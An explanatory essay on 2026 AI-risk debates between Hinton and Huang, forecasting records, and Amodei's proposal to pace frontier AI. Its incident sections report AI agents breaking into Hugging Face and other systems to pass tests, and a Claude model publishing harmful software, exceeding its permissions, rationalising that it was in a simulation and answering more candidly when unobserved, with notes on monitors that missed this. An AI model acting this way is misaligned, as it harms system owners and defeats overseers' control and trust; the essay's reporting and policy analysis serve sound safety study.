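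OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside test environments. It also reported that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents.

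### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. The testers told Claude that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave it access. In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database.

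In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had trusted those statements too readily. Its researchers edited the evidence available to Mythos 5 and re-ran the model from various points in the incident. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it continued in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

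Anthropic called this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It called the other main fault recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Another model, used for internal research, stopped once it realised that the systems were real, though in most re-runs it kept going. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it lacked permission.

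Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. These findings are more reassuring about the models' actions than about their honesty, because Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The model's internal activity also gave weak signs that what it wrote did not always match what it was computing. The findings do not cover a separate case, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

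Anthropic was judging its own products, so it had an interest in a mild verdict. But it withdrew its earlier, milder explanation and signed an agreement giving METR wide access for an independent investigation. It also cited the incidents as a reason to slow frontier AI development, a policy its chief executive was already promoting.

### Do the incidents support Hinton's argument?

The incidents support the part of Hinton's argument about subgoals better than any evidence available a year earlier. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face or to gain control of other computers. They did so because it seemed useful for passing a test, which is how Hinton expects an AI to adopt control as a subgoal. The incidents also show that agents can knowingly exceed the limits people set for them.

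This evidence doesn't show that the agents were trying to gain power over people. They were only trying to get a good score. Similarly, a burglar who breaks into a school to steal exam answers commits a serious crime, but he isn't trying to take over the government.

The evidence on survival partly goes against Hinton. Some of OpenAI's agents deliberately risked their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to give the others information. Agents with a strong desire to survive would probably not do this. The behavior is consistent with the more careful version of the argument, in which an agent keeps itself running only as long as that serves its goal. Many of these agents also believed they had already ruined their own chances of passing, so they had little to lose.

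The agents also communicated by writing messages, as people do, rather than by merging their weights. The investigators still thought the group had achieved things that a single agent probably could not have. Sharing knowledge may therefore matter when AI systems are being used, as well as when they are being trained.

Neither investigation found that an agent could resist a determined attempt to stop it. Most of the activity at Hugging Face ended when many of the agents' runs finished, for reasons the investigators don't know, and Hugging Face then cut off access. But nobody tested how the agents would react to being shut down, and the investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has said that its agents kept compromising its own systems after the period under investigation.

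The closest thing to evidence that AI can outwit its overseers comes from Anthropic's tests of its monitoring systems. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to believe the model was in a simulation. But that monitor was an AI, not a person, and other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

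### Does disaster need a long chain of human decisions?

The best reply to Hinton accepts that agents misbehave but denies that this leads to a takeover. It comes from Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at IIT Madras, a leading Indian engineering university. He told Warrier that AI can't affect the real world without a long set of human decisions, and said there is no "clean path from AI development to human extermination". An AI that designed a deadly virus, for example, would still need people to make and release it.

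The incidents partly support Huang's view of safety as an engineering problem. Hundreds of capable agents worked together for days, the damage was to computer systems, and companies then learned from what had happened. In Anthropic's later recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement in a few months, but 30% is still a very bad failure rate, and the newer models may behave differently outside a simulation.

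However, companies remove some links in this chain when they let agents act without approval, and other links fail by accident. For example, Claude was connected to the internet during those exercises, though nobody at Anthropic had decided to connect it.

Repeated attempts also weaken the chain. Suppose an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting past every safeguard. If 20,000 agents each try once, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. This is a good reason to expect more break-ins, but a much weaker reason to expect extinction. If each agent's chance of causing extinction were one in a trillion, the chance that any of the 20,000 would do so would still be only about one in 50 million. Ravindran and Hinton would presumably agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how small each agent's chance is.

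Ravindran's objection is strongest while people keep making the decisions. Warrier (2026) reports in *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity* that Ravindran's biggest fear is that people will "rush to deploy it before AI is ready". Doing so would remove the protection he relies on. He therefore gives a good reason to think a takeover is avoidable, but a weaker reason to think people will avoid it.

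### AI that cares about people

Hinton doubts that people could keep control of a superintelligence by force or supervision, so he proposes making it care about them. He told Zhao in December 2025 that he had held this view for only a few months. His model is a mother with a baby. She is far more capable than the baby but does what it needs, because evolution gave her strong feelings towards it. She can't bear to hear it cry, and her hormones reward her for looking after it. By October 2026 Hinton was saying that humanity is "toast" unless AI learns to care about people, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026).

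A superintelligence could rewrite its own program to remove the caring, but Hinton argues that it wouldn't want to. Most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instinct, even if life would be easier without it, because they know their child would suffer. Someone who cares about a child judges any change, including a change to their own feelings, by how it would affect the child. If one AI went wrong anyway, Hinton expects that only other caring AIs could restrain it.

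The main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI a particular motive, or how to check that it has one. Training rewards behaviour, so a model that cares about people and a model that has learned to act as if it does could behave identically in every test, and then differently once they had the power to do as they liked. The 2026 incidents strengthen this objection because they show that developers can't reliably remove recklessness, and so are a long way from being able to make a model care about people. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious, and it could not find a single cause in the training.

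Hinton's answer about rewriting also creates a problem for him. If an AI that cares would protect its caring, an AI with a slightly wrong goal would protect that goal for the same reason. Developers would then have to get the motive right before the AI became powerful enough to resist correction. They can practise on weaker models, but they couldn't be sure that what worked on those would work on more powerful ones.

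The proposal also gives up human control, which many people want to keep, so it addresses the risk of extinction more than the risk of takeover. "We are the babies", Hinton told Zhao, and he expects technology leaders to resist the idea because they assume that people must stay in charge. A baby can influence its mother but can't overrule her. If the plan succeeded, people would survive and perhaps live very well, but they could no longer stop or correct the AI.

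He may be right that this is the best outcome available once superintelligence exists. The alternative, which he has also asked for, is to hold off building it until someone has a better plan. Either way he wants more research, and complained to Kennedy that people are "not putting nearly enough effort" into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI.

### The warning of an AI "Chernobyl"

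In early November 2026, Hinton gave a much more specific warning, of a large incident that year or the next. He told *The Guardian* that it would be AI's own Chernobyl, a reference to the 1986 explosion at a Soviet nuclear power station. EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026) gives his two examples: an attack that causes a major brownout (a drop in the electricity supply) and an incident that stops the financial system for a week. The Ukrainian site InternetUA explains that he was comparing the scale of the consequences, not predicting a nuclear accident.

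Reports differ on how confident Hinton was that such an incident would happen. EconoTimes writes that it could, while Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, says it is only a matter of time. InternetUA's quotation from Hinton is closer to Landymore's version, and in it he adds that the disaster might be enough to make people pay attention.

The evidence supports the warning more directly than it supports the takeover argument. Agents have already broken into companies' systems without instructions to do so, and electricity companies have computer systems too. The prediction doesn't require superintelligence or a desire for power. It could also come true without any loss of control, since InternetUA reports that Hinton had in mind both autonomous agents and people who use them as weapons. A blackout in 2027 would therefore not show that he is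 right about a takeover, particularly if criminals caused it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The agents in July left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read, but more capable agents might not leave such a record.

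## Have Hinton's predictions been wrong, as Huang says?

Some of Hinton's predictions have been wrong, but not all. The best-known failure is his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. The United States now has more radiologists than it had then and still doesn't have enough. But he was right about neural networks, which he defended for decades while most of his colleagues doubted them, and which now bring Nvidia most of its revenue. Many of his other forecasts, including the one Huang was attacking, either have no date or have a date that hasn't arrived yet.

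### The exchange

On 23 September, *The New York Times* released an interview of Huang by its columnist Ezra Klein, who asked about Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes the collapse of society. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, refers to an interview Hinton gave CNN in August and doesn't mention NDTV, so Huang was probably not replying to the NDTV interview.

"All of his predictions have been wrong," Huang said, as Constantin reports. "Enough predictions." According to Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, his example was the advice about radiologists. He also said that the 10% figure was "not grounded on science" and that such forecasts do harm because young people may not go to college if they expect AI to take the jobs they would train for. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, took the interview as a broader complaint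 that worrying about extinction diverts attention.

The two men hardly disagree about the science, since Hinton had told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess".

Hinton answered Huang in *The Guardian* on 13 October. He said he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said nobody would get on a bus if they were told it had a 10% chance of crashing. He added that AI agents going rogue and communicating among themselves had sounded like science fiction only a few years earlier, "and it's all happened".

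The attack on Hugging Face fits that description, and Huang was still using the phrase "science fiction" about warnings of AI doom in July, when it took place. Hinton would deserve more credit if he had given a date and a probability beforehand. His distinction between a risk and a prediction is a fair defence of the 10–20% figure, which doesn't imply that a disaster will happen, but not of what he said about radiologists, which he presented as a certainty.

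### Is AI like a bus that might crash?

Most people would refuse Hinton's bus because they would lose little by waiting for another or walking. People would lose more by slowing AI down, because some would have to wait longer for treatments that AI helps to discover.

A bus to a hospital would be a closer comparison. Suppose a passenger has a 30% chance of dying unless he has an operation that always works. He should board, since a 10% chance of dying in a crash is better than a 30% chance of dying at home. If his illness had only a 2% chance of killing him, he should stay off. So whether to board depends on both the 10% risk and the risk of not travelling.

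The comparison also understates the danger because a passenger decides only for himself, whereas a company that builds a dangerous AI exposes everybody to the risk, including people who would have refused it.

A week before the *Guardian* article, Hinton told the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that AI was too valuable in science, medicine and education for people to reject it because of the risk, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He wanted companies to prove that a frontier model is safe before they release it, as drug makers have to do with new drugs.

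### The advice to stop training radiologists

Hinton made his forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, at a conference in Toronto on 24 November 2016 (the date given in Kawthalkar's *Should I have become a radiologist?*). He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He said people should stop training radiologists immediately because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. Inside Story also quotes his next sentence, which critics often leave out: "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The ten-year deadline passed in November 2026.

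Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from the advice to stop training people. Hinton was an expert on what neural networks could learn, but not on how hospitals work.

The advice was plainly bad. The number of practising radiologists in the US rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022 (AuntMinnie, *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*), only just keeping up with the population. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the growth over the past ten years at about 10%. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 employers had 7,469 vacancies, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days.

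An official count by AAMC, the association of American medical colleges, did show a 2.4% fall in the number of doctors in "radiology and diagnostic radiology", in a report whose comparisons run from 2016 to 2021. But AAMC counts some specialised radiologists separately, so part of the fall may only mean that more doctors specialised. The number rose from 27,197 in 2021 to 28,618 in 2024, according to *How 1 million active US physicians break down across 52 specialties*, from Becker's. Neither count shows anything like the collapse that Hinton expected.

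If the US had followed Hinton's advice, the shortage would be much worse. Training takes five or six years, so doctors who began in 2017 would have qualified in 2022 or 2023. The US takes on roughly 1,200 new trainees a year, so it would now be missing 5,000 to 6,000 radiologists, or about one in seven.

This also gives some support to Huang's point about harm. A trainee doctor writing in The New Republic knew "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions. The effect can't have been very large, since training positions rose by a third between 2010 and 2025. But patients are waiting longer for results, and even a few more radiologists would help them.

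### Was Hinton right about the scans?

Hinton was more accurate about what AI would be able to do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the results of a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI caught 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the same trial showed that using AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%.

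That result is impressive, but it differs somewhat from what Hinton predicted. The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show that AI does better alone. It also covered only one kind of scan. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, explains that most radiology models detect one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them for even a modest part of a day's work.

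Informed people still disagree about how capable AI has become. Knowable Magazine credits Hinton with foreseeing a machine that "matches or exceeds" doctors' performance. The head of New York City's public hospitals thinks AI could already replace a great many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* rejects that claim. Hinton's five-year prediction seems to have been wrong, and his ten-year prediction partly right.

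Hinton has conceded some of this. According to The Decoder, he told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been thinking only about image analysis and had expected change too soon, but he still thought he was right about the direction. His concession doesn't quite cover his original advice, which was to stop training doctors whose job includes much more than image analysis.

Gans says diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Radiologists also advise other doctors and supervise examinations, and some carry out procedures. Huang made this point earlier in 2026, when he said the pessimists had confused the task of reading scans with the whole job. Demand also grew, with the number of cases rising by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans cheaper and faster.

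The economist David Cutler disputes that demand has risen. He argued in 2026 that Americans were having fewer scans, which had helped to limit the shortage of radiologists (Radiology Business, *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists*). A research institute linked to the radiologists' professional body, which has an interest in the answer, pointed out that Cutler's main data stopped in 2016 and that the use of CT and MRI scans has increased substantially since then (Gonzalez, 2026, *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*). The institute has the better argument, because the older data can't show what happened after Hinton's forecast.

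Rules protected the profession as well. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and companies need new approval each time they retrain a model. Hinton went wrong partly because he overlooked the institutions that delay the use of technology that already works, and a reader could fairly suspect him of making the same mistake about AI takeover. But AI agents that write software or browse the web don't need a licensed person's signature, and Hinton is asking for an approval system much like the one that slowed AI in hospitals.

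### His other forecasts

Huang's claim that "all of" Hinton's predictions have been wrong is false, because Hinton was right about neural networks, the most successful judgement of his career. From the 1970s onwards he argued that neural networks could learn to see and use language by adjusting their connections, when most researchers preferred to write the rules themselves. The success of the 2012 network persuaded many of them.

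Hinton's prediction that neural networks would succeed is harder to judge as a forecast, because he set no deadline. A sceptic who said in 1990 that they wouldn't dominate AI within 20 years would have been right, even though Hinton was right in the end. He showed he could recognise a promising idea that others rejected, which is a different skill from knowing when it will succeed.

Hinton first expected superintelligence in 30 to 50 years, and he has since shortened that forecast twice, to perhaps ten years or fewer. None of these periods has ended, so nobody can yet say whether the forecasts were right. If superintelligence arrives within ten years, his original forecast will have been much too slow, the opposite of his error about radiology.

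The repeated shortening is itself a mild warning sign. A forecaster who expects to shorten an estimate again next year should shorten it now, so a good forecaster's revisions should go in both directions over time. But two revisions are too few to show a bias, and AI has progressed faster than most specialists expected.

In October Hinton also said that people might have only one or two years left to prepare. Nobody can check this warning, because no particular event would show that the time had run out.

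In December 2025 Hinton told CNN that AI would become able to replace many more jobs in 2026, and that the length of the tasks it could complete was doubling about every seven months. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, so progress on that measure was faster than he said. But AI's ability to replace workers doesn't mean they will be replaced, as the radiologists show, and he didn't say how many jobs would count as "many". His more recent view, according to Huxiu, is that AI will first automate well-defined tasks on computers, such as junior programming and data analysis. This forecast is about tasks rather than whole professions, so it avoids the mistake he made in 2016.

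### How good are Huang's forecasts?

Huang has also had to back away from a forecast. In January 2025 he said that very useful quantum computers were probably 15 to 30 years away, and the shares of companies developing them fell sharply. Two months later he invited the heads of several of these companies to an Nvidia event to explain why he was wrong. His forecast may still prove correct.

Some of Huang's predictions are too vague to fail. According to No Priors' notes for its interview with him at the start of 2026, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble”*, he argued that AI will raise productivity "without necessarily taking away jobs". That would be true whether AI took no jobs or millions. On another podcast that year, Huang said, "I think we've achieved AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as a person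 across most kinds of work. Lockwood quotes his explanation: an AI might create a simple app that billions of people briefly paid for, and the question had not required the business to last. He may be right by that definition, but few people would use it.

Huang gave Klein a forecast that people can check. According to Wallstreetcn's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火* (2026), he said the supply of AI computing would eventually exceed demand, but not in the next two or three years. He probably knows more about the market for AI chips than almost anyone, but he also sells them, and customers who expect a shortage tend to order early.

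Huang also told Klein that most AI companies put about 80% of their effort into making models more capable, and that he expected the balance to shift towards testing and safety. In May, he had argued that Hinton was wrong by claiming that ten times as many people work on keeping AI safe and useful as on making it smarter. The two claims are hard to reconcile, though he may have counted the work differently.

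### What a fair test needs

A forecast is only easy to judge if it names an event, a date and a probability in advance. Few of either man's forecasts do all three:

| Forecast | Made | Falls due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: AI will do better than radiologists | November 2016 | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Wrong at five years, partly right at ten |
| Hinton: 10–20% chance of human extinction | December 2024 | 2054 | Open |
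| Hinton: an AI "Chernobyl" | November 2026 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Huang: very useful quantum computers in 15 to 30 years | January 2025 | 2040 to 2055 | Open, though he has backed away from it |
| Huang: no oversupply of AI computing | September 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | Open |
| Huang: 0% chance of the world ending by 2030 | September 2026 | 2030 | Open |

The fact that no disaster has happened yet doesn't prove Hinton's 10–20% estimate wrong. By his own figures, a disaster will probably never happen. Suppose that in December 2024 someone thought a 20% risk over 30 years and no risk at all were equally likely. If the yearly risk is constant, Hinton's 20% implies a 98.5% chance of getting through the first two years safely. Two safe years should therefore lower that person's confidence in Hinton's figure only from 50% to 49.6%, and even 30 safe years should lower it only to 44%.

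Almost any outcome would fit Hinton's estimate, so the outcome is unlikely to show whether he was right or wrong. The estimate has to be judged on the arguments for it.

Forecasters often use the Brier score to compare probabilities with results. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtracts the forecast probability, and squares the difference, so a lower score is better. If Hinton and Huang were answering the same question, Huang's forecast of 0% would score 0 if no disaster happened and 1 if one did. Hinton's forecast of 20% would score 0.04 or 0.64. If the true risk were exactly 20%, Huang would get the better score four times out of five, even though his forecast was worse. Hinton's advantage would appear only over many similar questions, where his average would be 0.16 and Huang's 0.20.

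It would take many forecasts to show that someone's probabilities were too high. Suppose someone gave a 10% chance to each of 29 independent dangers. If those forecasts were accurate, there would be less than a 5% chance that none of the dangers happened (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047), so if none did, one could reasonably conclude that the forecasts were too high. But humanity has only one transition to superintelligence to observe.

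The radiology forecast was wrong, but by the same score its worst fault was overconfidence. "Completely obvious" suggests a probability of at least 95%, which scores about 0.90 when the event doesn't happen. If Hinton had given it 60%, he would have scored 0.36. He is now much more careful to say that he doesn't know.

A fair test would also use a forecaster's whole record, including forecasts that people have forgotten. Huang picked the one that people remember because it failed so visibly. That failure is a good reason to distrust Hinton's timing or his advice about professions he doesn't know well, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an AI more capable than people would stay under their control.

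## What slowdown did Amodei propose, and could it work?

Amodei proposed that companies building frontier models improve them more slowly, while outside evaluators work inside each company to check that it keeps its promises. He hoped this would gain a year or two for safety research. He did not specify a pace in his September essay, and the one firm limit he has added since would probably gain a few months. Governments have ways to slow AI further, but by December 2026 none had set a limit on the pace of its development.

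### The September essay

Amodei wanted companies to slow "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He was not asking them to stop training models, and he expected progress to still seem fast.

He cared most about what researchers would do with the time. If a slowdown gave them "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, he thought they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks the 2023 pause letter made little sense because studying alignment in the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can examine how this happens and try to prevent it.

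Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei was worried that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability for this.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

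1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. The evaluators check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because the law may forbid some of this.
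3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments and find ways to verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. That step does not slow anything by itself, but without it outsiders could not tell whether a company was keeping to a limit.

The essay reversed Amodei's earlier position. In January he considered a slowdown basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026). That problem remains, and the third step depends on solving it.

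### The waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also restrict the use of AI to build better AI, and let the government regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

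The most specific part of Amodei's proposal restricts the use of AI to build AI. A company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version and has delayed one pretraining run by six weeks.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time this would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the group's model, a 60–90 day wait delays AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining gains only two or three days, though Lifland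 thinks that figure is slightly too low.

The effects are small because research continues during the wait. Suppose a new model would make a company's research 20% faster. If the company can't use it for 75 days, its researchers keep using the old model and lose only the extra 20%, or 15 days of work at the old speed (0.2 × 75). The loss grows if the improvements are larger or come in quick succession.

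These are median results with wide uncertainty, and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But he generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even twice his highest estimate would be a delay of ten months, less than the year or two Amodei wanted.

### How far did Altman's and Musk's support go?

Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also supported it, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*.

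In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune reported. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI in case that became necessary, and in September Amodei said a slowdown was now needed.

None of the chief executives named a speed, a date or a penalty in their endorsements. Musk's three-word endorsement commits him to very little. He also supported a slowdown in 2023, when he signed the pause letter, but he announced his own AI company within four months.

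OpenAI has done somewhat more. It postponed its initial public offering until 2027, according to *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026). The delay may spare it some pressure from investors, although companies postpone offerings for many reasons. In November, Pachocki also proposed a way to set limits that several companies could share.

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that when people talk about pacing AI, "no one knows what that means." This vagueness probably helped rivals agree, but it will make the agreement harder to enforce.

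### What exactly did Hinton endorse?

Hinton endorsed the aim of slowing AI development and said he agreed with Amodei. The reports of his NDTV interview don't connect him with embedded evaluators or with any particular limit. He can't have meant the waiting period, since Amodei had not proposed it yet.

In October, Hinton suggested requiring companies to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. This rule is stricter than Amodei's plan in one way. Amodei would let the government block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, but officials would have to show that the risk exists. However, Amodei would also let the government stop a company from training a model or using it internally, which a rule about release would not cover.

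The 2023 letter applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Hinton called the pause "utterly unrealistic" because he thought it wouldn't happen, whereas Amodei's objection was that the time would be wasted. The 2025 statement Hinton signed called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. It set no date and left companies free to improve AI short of superintelligence.

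Hinton's three positions are consistent with each other. A pause was unrealistic in 2023 partly because the leading companies rejected it, but by September 2026 their chief executives were asking for slower progress themselves.

### Limits on computing power

A government could cap the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. Such a cap is attractive because inspectors can count chips, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

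A model's capability depends on much more than the size of its training run. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. He writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26, so a cap on training compute at that level would not have restricted those models.

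A fixed cap also becomes weaker over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, after a year, a company at the cap could train a model as good as one that would previously have needed six times the limit.

But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips. Lifland therefore prefers to cap all the computing power a company uses to make AI more capable, including for experiments. This would slow both the discovery of better algorithms and the training of large models.

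Companies would then have a reason to relabel experiments as safety research or product development and go on as before. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that would prevent this. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but the company would then have no reason to spend its remaining computing power on safety. They exempt some safety and product work, and in doubtful cases they would rather restrict harmless work than allow work that speeds up AI. Someone would still have to judge those cases, probably with the company's lawyers arguing against restriction.

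### Limits on capability

Limiting what a model can do would be more direct, if people could agree on how to measure it. Pachocki suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of its first stage of training. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the loss is lower when it gives a high probability to what actually comes next. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

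Kaplan sees three problems with this, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. First, loss doesn't register what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for completing tasks. OpenAI's models show how much this matters:

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
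| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

The second problem is that a company can change the number by adjusting its training or the format of the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score, so a model can learn to cheat.

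Companies also measure loss with their own software, so the slopes of their curves are comparable but the loss figures are not. Kaplan would combine measures of a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of these at once, but regulators would have to decide what to do if the measures gave conflicting results.

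The tests are another weakness. Kinniment and colleagues at METR found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test can't measure further improvement, so an evaluator might not notice that the model had exceeded a limit.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes monitoring companies as well as their models, by having companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. These figures would be useful for a speed limit because they could give warning before a more capable model exists.

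### Approval before release

Governments already require approval for new drugs and aircraft, so approval for AI models would be the most familiar method. In June, Amodei proposed mandatory testing and giving the government legal power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

The US government has shown that it can take a model off the market. Parekh writes that in June it withdrew Anthropic's best models for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. The companies evidently obeyed, so the harder part is deciding when to use this power.

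Requiring approval slows AI only indirectly, because a company that can't sell a model earns less from it and may have less to spend on the next one. But if the rule covers only release, the company can still use the model internally to build a better one. Such a rule also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. Both are reasons to cover internal use, as Amodei proposes.

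### Would companies keep to the limits?

A company that slows down risks losing customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to break a voluntary agreement even if all of them would prefer that everyone kept it. To address this, Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the companies. He concedes that Anthropic's own reports are not enough, since "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

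In an early trial of this, METR had extensive access to Anthropic in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a sensible concern for someone who wants a slowdown. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that material was missing, which is more than the public usually learns. But outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

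Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right that inspection alone doesn't deter anyone. If a company would earn $10 billion by breaking a limit and has an even chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $20 billion to make obeying the better choice. Blocking the model would be a simpler penalty, and Amodei's November essay supports giving the government that power.

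### Would China overtake the United States?

The LessWrong writer josefely (2026) explains in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work because each country fears that the other will use the time to get ahead. Both therefore race, even if both would be safer going slowly.

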